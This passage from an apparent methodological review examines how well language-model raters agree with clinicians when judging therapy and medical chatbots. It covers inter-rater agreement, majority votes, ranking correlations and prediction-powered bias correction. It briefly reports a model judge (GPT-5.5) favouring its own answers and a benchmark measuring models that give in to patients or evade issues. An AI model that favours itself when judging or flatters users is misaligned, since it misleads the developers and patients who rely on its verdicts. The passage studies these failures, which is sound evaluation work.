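|---|---|---|
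| The same expert on two occasions | 66% | 90% |
| Two experts from the same school | 64% | 84% |
| Two experts from different schools | 63% | 50% |

In the first panel, experts contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another. More raters, shorter transcripts or better training would help. In the second panel, each expert's preferences are consistent, and adding more experts won't resolve the disagreement between them.

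A large divided panel could produce a stable but arbitrary winner. If 60% of its members come from the school that prefers A, A will win most votes, and a second panel with the same mix will confirm the result. A panel with the opposite mix will choose B just as reliably. High averaged reliability shows that similar experts would probably give a similar result, but not that a panel from another school would.

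Training everyone on one rubric doesn't resolve such a dispute either. If all the experts learn to apply the MITI, they will probably agree on A, but only because the researchers have adopted one school's criteria. Adopting them is reasonable if the interviewer is meant to practise motivational interviewing. Otherwise, researchers should report each school's verdicts separately. None of the studies described here appears to have reported verdicts this way or had experts judge the same transcript twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was error.

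### What lay people miss

People without clinical training are cheaper and easier to recruit than clinicians, and they are more like the people who will use these systems. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they notice the same things as clinicians. GPT-5.6 wrote three replies to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice: one without special instructions, one as the person's close friend and one as their therapist.

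Chi and colleagues distinguished soothing a person from offering another view and from endorsing the person's own account of what happened or who is to blame. If the bus driver wrote that her daughter was cruel for refusing to ride with her, the reply "It must hurt when she won't get in the car" would soothe her. "That is cruel, after everything you've done for her" would also endorse her judgement. The friend's and the therapist's replies were both more soothing than the default's. The friend's also contained more endorsement and fewer alternative views than the default's, while the therapist's contained less endorsement and more alternative views.

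Lay raters found the three kinds of reply similarly helpful and desirable. A majority of lay raters noticed endorsement in only 60% of the replies where two clinically trained annotators both saw it. They were better at recognising its absence, with a specificity of 86%.

The study covers only single replies and doesn't show that the friend's replies harmed anyone. The concern that endorsement could make a conflict worse is an inference from research on people who dwell on their problems together. Still, lay raters can't weigh a difference they don't see. Their preferences can show which interviewer people would like to talk to, but clinicians are needed to judge what the interviewer is doing.

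### What a majority vote hides

Researchers often combine several experts' verdicts by majority vote, which hides disagreement. In VERA-MH, the three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. All three differed on the remaining one, and the psychologist's rating was used. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, but when Bentley and colleagues counted it as a fourth rater alongside the individual clinicians, agreement among all four was 0.76.

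A majority can also outvote the only expert who noticed a serious problem. Suppose an interviewer misses a sign of suicide risk, and each of three experts independently has a 40% chance of spotting the omission. At least one will spot it 78% of the time, but a majority will do so only 35% of the time. A majority vote is a reasonable summary of which of two interviewers experts generally prefer, if the report also gives the split. But if even one expert reports a missed danger, someone should check the transcript.

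## How far a model rater agrees with experts

The closest published test of a model rater against clinicians is in *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where language models explained diagnoses, medicines and warning signs to simulated patients leaving hospital. The patients differed in education, health literacy and emotional style. For each of 49 cases, a nurse and a physician chose the better of two models' outputs on five criteria, including overall preference. The model rater, DeepSeek-V3, gave scores instead of choosing directly, and Yao and colleagues compared its combined scores with the clinicians' choices.

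| Who is compared | Match rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and physician | 85.7% | 0.715 |
| Model rater and clinicians | 79.6% | 0.591 |

These match rates correspond to 42 of 49 cases for the clinicians and 39 for the model rater, a difference of only three cases. The 95% interval around the model rater's match rate runs from about 66% to 89%, which includes the clinicians' rate. Both kappas imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the verdicts were fairly evenly split and the model rater couldn't have done well by always choosing the same side.

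However, the models in this study were teaching patients, and a rater can check fairly easily whether an explanation covered a medicine. Agreement may be lower when the rater judges how well an interviewer encouraged a client to talk.

### Why agreement between experts is the yardstick

The nurse and the physician agreed on 42 of 49 cases. On the other seven, a rater can match at most one of them, so its average match rate with the two can't exceed (42 + 3.5) / 49, or 93%. A match rate of 80% would be poor if experts agreed with one another on 98% of pairs, but very good if they agreed on 70%.

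A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose most experts would prefer the same transcript in each pair, and each expert independently chooses it 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both choose that transcript or both choose the other, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. A model that always chose the transcript most experts prefer would agree with each expert 80% of the time.

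| Who is judging | Match with one expert | Match with the majority of five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 68% | 77% |
| A model that always gives the usual verdict | 80% | 94% |

This model beats the experts' 68% because its verdicts are less noisy, even if it notices nothing that they miss. The table also shows why both figures must use the same standard. A model exactly as good as one expert would match the majority 77% of the time, so comparing that figure with the 68% would make the model look nine points better than the experts.

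*PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel of model raters scored the quality of triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) within one point of clinicians 84% of the time. The clinicians scored within one point of one another 70% of the time.

An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and lay people judged the same answers.

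| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 instructed to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The instruction to act as an expert seems to have helped by four percentage points in each field, which is probably a single question. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once.

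The experts' explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to overlook such problems. It also treated detailed answers as clear, while the psychologists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date, but a rater that agrees well with lay people may still agree less well with clinicians.

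### A rater that always chose the same side

Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, trained a small model to write better replies to people seeking support and compared it with the untrained version. GPT-5 rated the replies by playing 50 patients, whose descriptions came from a survey of people with recent mental health problems, and a majority vote decided each comparison.

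Six licensed clinicians then compared the two models' replies to 100 Reddit posts without knowing which model had written which reply. They gave separate verdicts on seven criteria, with ties allowed. For two of these criteria, Beikzadeh and colleagues report how often the rater, GPT-5, matched the clinicians' majority verdict and, for comparison, how often each clinician matched the majority of the other five. This *leave-one-out* comparison holds the clinicians to nearly the same standard as the model. Both match rates leave out ties, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, includes them.

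| Criterion | GPT-5 and the majority | One clinician and the majority of the others | Fleiss' kappa among clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 70.3% | 65.5% | 0.048 |
| Safety | 71.6% | 80.0% | 0.184 |

On overall preference, GPT-5 chose the trained model on every question for which the clinicians had a majority. The published counts imply that there were 91 such questions and that the majority preferred the trained model on 64 of them, so GPT-5 agreed with the majority 70.3% of the time. This rate appears higher than the average clinician's, but always choosing the trained model would produce the same rate, so the kappa between GPT-5 and the majority is 0.

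Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. They cite another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one answer dominates. For overall preference, though, the result shows only that GPT-5 and the clinicians favoured the same model. It can't show whether GPT-5 can identify the questions on which that model gave the worse reply.

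The safety result is a better test because GPT-5's verdicts were split about 54 to 46. On safety, GPT-5 fell eight points short of the clinicians.

GPT-5's accuracy generally rose as the clinicians' consensus grew stronger, though not at every step, as one would expect of a rater that handles clear cases well and struggles with ambiguous ones. On overall preference, however, GPT-5 always chose the trained model, so any rise in accuracy there only means that the clinicians agreed most strongly when they also preferred that model.

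### The same winner but a different order

A developer comparing several interviewers needs the whole ranking, or at least the top of it. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' rankings with models' rankings. In June 2026, 149 US physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers.

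The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria, and the model raters mostly agreed. They ordered the other systems quite differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs, or 30 over the five criteria. The last column of the table follows from the average correlations.

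| Rater | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

A random order would match the physicians on 15 pairs. GPT-5.5 did worse than that largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every criterion. Some of the other reversals matter less. On accuracy, the physicians hardly distinguished Claude from Gemini, whose wins minus losses came to −1.5% and −2.1% of their respective comparisons. Putting those two in the wrong order still lowers tau as much as putting the first- and last-placed models in the wrong order.

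The model raters also gave more extreme margins than the physicians. One reason may be their instructions, which told them to use the full scale and to call a tie only if two answers were indistinguishable. The physicians called ties freely, rating Claude's and Gemini's answers about equal on accuracy 45% of the time.

Even a rater that always matches the majority of experts could also greatly exaggerate a lead. Suppose 65% of physicians prefer A's answer to every question. A's win rate is then 65% if a different physician judges each question, but 100% if the judge is a model that always predicts the majority. Something similar happened in the psychotherapy study, where GPT-5 gave the trained model almost every overall win and the clinicians' majority gave it about 70%.

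The study tested single answers to doctors' questions, so its correlations may not hold for interviews. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, about half of whom had accounts with the company. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and its tool also led among physicians without accounts. However, only 1.2% of the physicians invited completed the survey, and the study judges both the answers and the model raters by their preferences.

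### Easy pairs and close ones

An overall match rate depends heavily on which pairs it includes. Suppose interviewers A and B are both good and C is poor. A model rater matches the experts on 95% of comparisons involving C, but on only 55% of comparisons between A and B. If the three pairings are equally common, its overall match rate is 82%, slightly higher than the rater's match rate in DischargeSim. But for a developer choosing between A and B, its verdicts are only slightly more useful than chance.

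Adding weak interviewers makes the rater look even better. With A, B and eight poor interviewers, there are 45 pairings, and only one is between A and B. If the rater matches the experts 95% of the time on the other 44, its overall match rate rises to 94%, although it is no better at choosing between A and B. PsychePass suggests that such differences in agreement occur in practice, since its rater agreed least with the counsellors on matches between strong models.

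Some validation studies leave out pairs on which experts disagree. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested model raters on 576 pairs of answers to difficult medical cases, including only pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. The best rater, Gemma-4-31B, reached a kappa of 0.583, which rose to 0.715 on the 495 pairs left after excluding ties. Its agreement with clinicians is probably lower on disputed pairs.

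Their comparisons of medical models show what happens when the competitors are close. The figures are win rates against MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model.

| Competitor | Gemma-4-31B as rater | Qwen3.8-27B as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | 58.8% | 52.8% |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| Apertus-70B before medical training | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Both raters find the untrained Apertus model far worse than MedGemma and the trained one worse, but they disagree on how much worse the trained one is. In the closest comparison, the first rater finds a clear win, while the second finds a lead small enough to be due to chance. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore describe their model as level with or ahead of MedGemma, depending on the rater.

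Leaving out ties similarly raises match rates, as it did in ESC-Judge. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, pairs of model raters agreed 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither rater called a tie. The study cites earlier figures for human raters, which rise from 63% to 81% when ties are left out. A rater that matches experts on 80% of pairs with ties left out may therefore be no better than one that matches them on 65% with ties counted.

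A model rater can also agree closely with experts overall but miss a rare verdict. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three models labelled 95 simulated emergency consultations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model playing the doctor had given in to the patient, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. But the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which one physician applied to 5% of conversations and the other to 11%. A developer worried about such evasion couldn't rely on this panel to detect it.

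Agreement between a model rater and experts is most useful when researchers report it separately for each pair of interviewers, include ties, and also report how far the experts agree with each other on the same pairs.

### Agreement on different dimensions

A model rater may be good enough for only some dimensions. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three experts with psychiatric training and four model raters scored replies to 1,000 messages about mental health. The researchers then used the intraclass correlation for each model's average scores to test whether the raters ranked nine language models in the same order as the experts.

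| Dimension | Correlation with experts, lowest to highest rater | Experts' average scores for the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 3.07–4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 3.32–4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 3.62–4.60 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 4.08–4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 4.46–4.96 |

The correlations for empathy are nearly as high as those for guidance but much less certain. GPT-4o's was 0.84, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.89. The model raters also scored empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did. That would matter for deciding whether an interviewer is empathic enough, but not for comparing two interviewers if it raised both their scores equally.

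Badawi and colleagues suggest that models may lack the expertise to judge safety and relevance. For safety, another possible explanation is that the experts gave almost every model a high score, as the last column shows, which left few differences for a rater to reproduce. The same lack of variation made experts look unreliable when they rated softening sustain talk and the simulated clients had none to soften. Testing model raters on replies with planted safety failures would show which explanation is right.

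In MeditronFO, the kappa on safety was 0.311 between the rater and the clinicians and 0.306 between clinicians. The rater therefore meets the usual standard of agreeing with experts as well as they agree with one another, but this is weak evidence that it can judge safety, because the clinicians barely agreed.

### When uncorrected verdicts still give the right order

A rater can make many mistakes and still rank interviewers correctly, provided that it makes the same mistakes with all of them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove this for raters that mark each answer as good or bad. If experts would call a share π of an interviewer's sessions good, and the rater passes a share *s* of the good sessions and a share *f* of the bad ones, then

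share passed = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × π

As long as *s* is larger than *f*, the interviewer with the higher share of good sessions also gets the higher pass rate. Suppose 60% of A's sessions and 70% of B's are good. A rater that passes 80% of good sessions (*s*) and 30% of bad ones (*f*) will pass 60% of A's sessions and 65% of B's, correctly ranking B above A.

Now suppose A writes longer replies and the rater is biased towards longer replies, so that it passes 90% of A's good sessions and 50% of A's bad ones. A's pass rate rises to 74%, and A overtakes B. More sessions would shrink the usual margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias, because that margin reflects only which sessions were sampled and is calculated as if the rater's judgements were correct.

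When a rater chooses among three or more marks instead of two, it can rank models in the wrong order even if it makes the same mistakes on each. Vossler and colleagues found that rankings by model raters were robust on some benchmarks and fragile on others. Without expert verdicts, a developer can't be sure whether their ranking is robust.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A developer can use a small set of expert verdicts to estimate the model rater's bias, then subtract that bias from a much larger set of model verdicts. This technique is called *prediction-powered inference*, after a 2023 *Science* article by Angelopoulos and colleagues that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites.

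Suppose a model rater prefers interviewer A to interviewer B in 65% of 1,000 transcript pairs. Experts judge another 100 pairs and prefer A in 57% of them, while the model prefers A in 66% of the same 100. The model therefore seems to favour A by nine points, and the corrected win rate is

*M* + (*e* − *m*) = 65% + (57% − 66%) = 56%

where *M* is the model's figure for the large sample, and *e* and *m* are the experts' and the model's figures for the small one.

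The uncertainty has two sources. One is the choice of the 1,000 pairs, and the other is the estimate of the bias from only 100:

standard error = √[variance of the model's verdicts / 1,000 + variance of (expert − model) / 100]

For the second part, each pair counts as 0 if the expert and the model agree, 1 if only the expert prefers A, and −1 if only the model does. If they disagree on 21 of the 100 pairs and the model chooses A nine more times than the expert, then only the model chose A on 15 pairs and only the expert did on 6. The two parts have standard errors of 1.5 and 4.5 points, which combine to 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 65%, so A may not be better. Without the correction, the interval would have been 62% to 68%, and A would have looked clearly better.

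The correction removes the bias but adds little precision here. The 100 expert verdicts alone have a standard error of 5.0 points, so 1,000 model verdicts have reduced it by only 0.3. An improved version, PPI++, gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are less informative:

*e* + λ × (*M* − *m*)

If λ is 1, this is the simple correction, and if λ is 0, it does not use the model. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for the same example, with λ chosen to minimize the error.

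| Model and experts agree on | Experts alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction | Expert verdicts that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 of 100 pairs | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 113 |
| 79 of 100 pairs | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 142 |
| 89 of 100 pairs | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 226 |

At 69% agreement, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the model. At 79%, close to the level in DischargeSim, the weighted version makes 100 expert verdicts as precise as 142 would be without the model. More model verdicts would hardly help, since even a million would reduce the error only from 4.2 to 4.1. The number of expert verdicts and the model's agreement with them limit how far the error can fall.

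Tests on chatbots suggest that a model rater's verdicts need correction and that correction has limits. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examined three close comparisons, with true win rates of 45.1%, 49.6% and 52.3%. When the model rater's bias was substantial, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals, including those from PPI++, contained it about as often as they should. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's preferences matched people's on 68% of comparisons. The study's remedy was a program trained to predict where the two would agree, so that less reliable verdicts could be filtered out.

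### What the correction needs

The expert sample must be drawn at random from the same kind of pairs as the large sample, and the model must judge both with the same prompt. Choosing pairs on which clinicians are unanimous would make the rater's bias look smaller than it is. A developer can include more of the hard pairs, but must then give them less weight in the calculation. If several pairs share a client, the margin of error should be calculated by resampling clients.

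Researchers must also estimate the bias separately for each pair of interviewers. A rater that favours A over B by nine points because A's replies are longer may have no such bias between B and C. Vossler and colleagues note that methods of this kind need expert labels for every new model and benchmark, which makes them hard to use on a large scale.

The corrected figure also reflects the experts' preferences, including those of their school of therapy. The developer must decide whether *e* should record individual verdicts or majority votes. Majority votes widen a consistent lead, so the two can give different win rates. Both are valid, but they measure different things. Using one expert per pair instead of three lets the same budget cover three times as many pairs.

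Experts remain necessary even when the model rater is very good. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that model verdicts can make a ranking less uncertain and reduce the number of human verdicts needed. But it proves that if the share of comparisons sent to people shrinks towards zero, the estimated win rates can't keep improving at the normal rate as the data grow.

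The expert time needed rises quickly with the number of interviewers. If a pair of long transcripts takes 32 minutes to read, one expert needs about 53 hours to read 100 pairs. Correcting all 15 pairings of six interviewers this way would take 800 hours. Szymanski and colleagues suggest letting model raters eliminate the weakest systems and having experts judge the rest. With two finalists, the experts would need only 53 hours, and they would spend them on the comparison where the model's judgement is least reliable. The developer should first check that the model rater hasn't eliminated a good interviewer for being brief, for instance by having an expert read a few of the sessions that eliminated interviewers lost.
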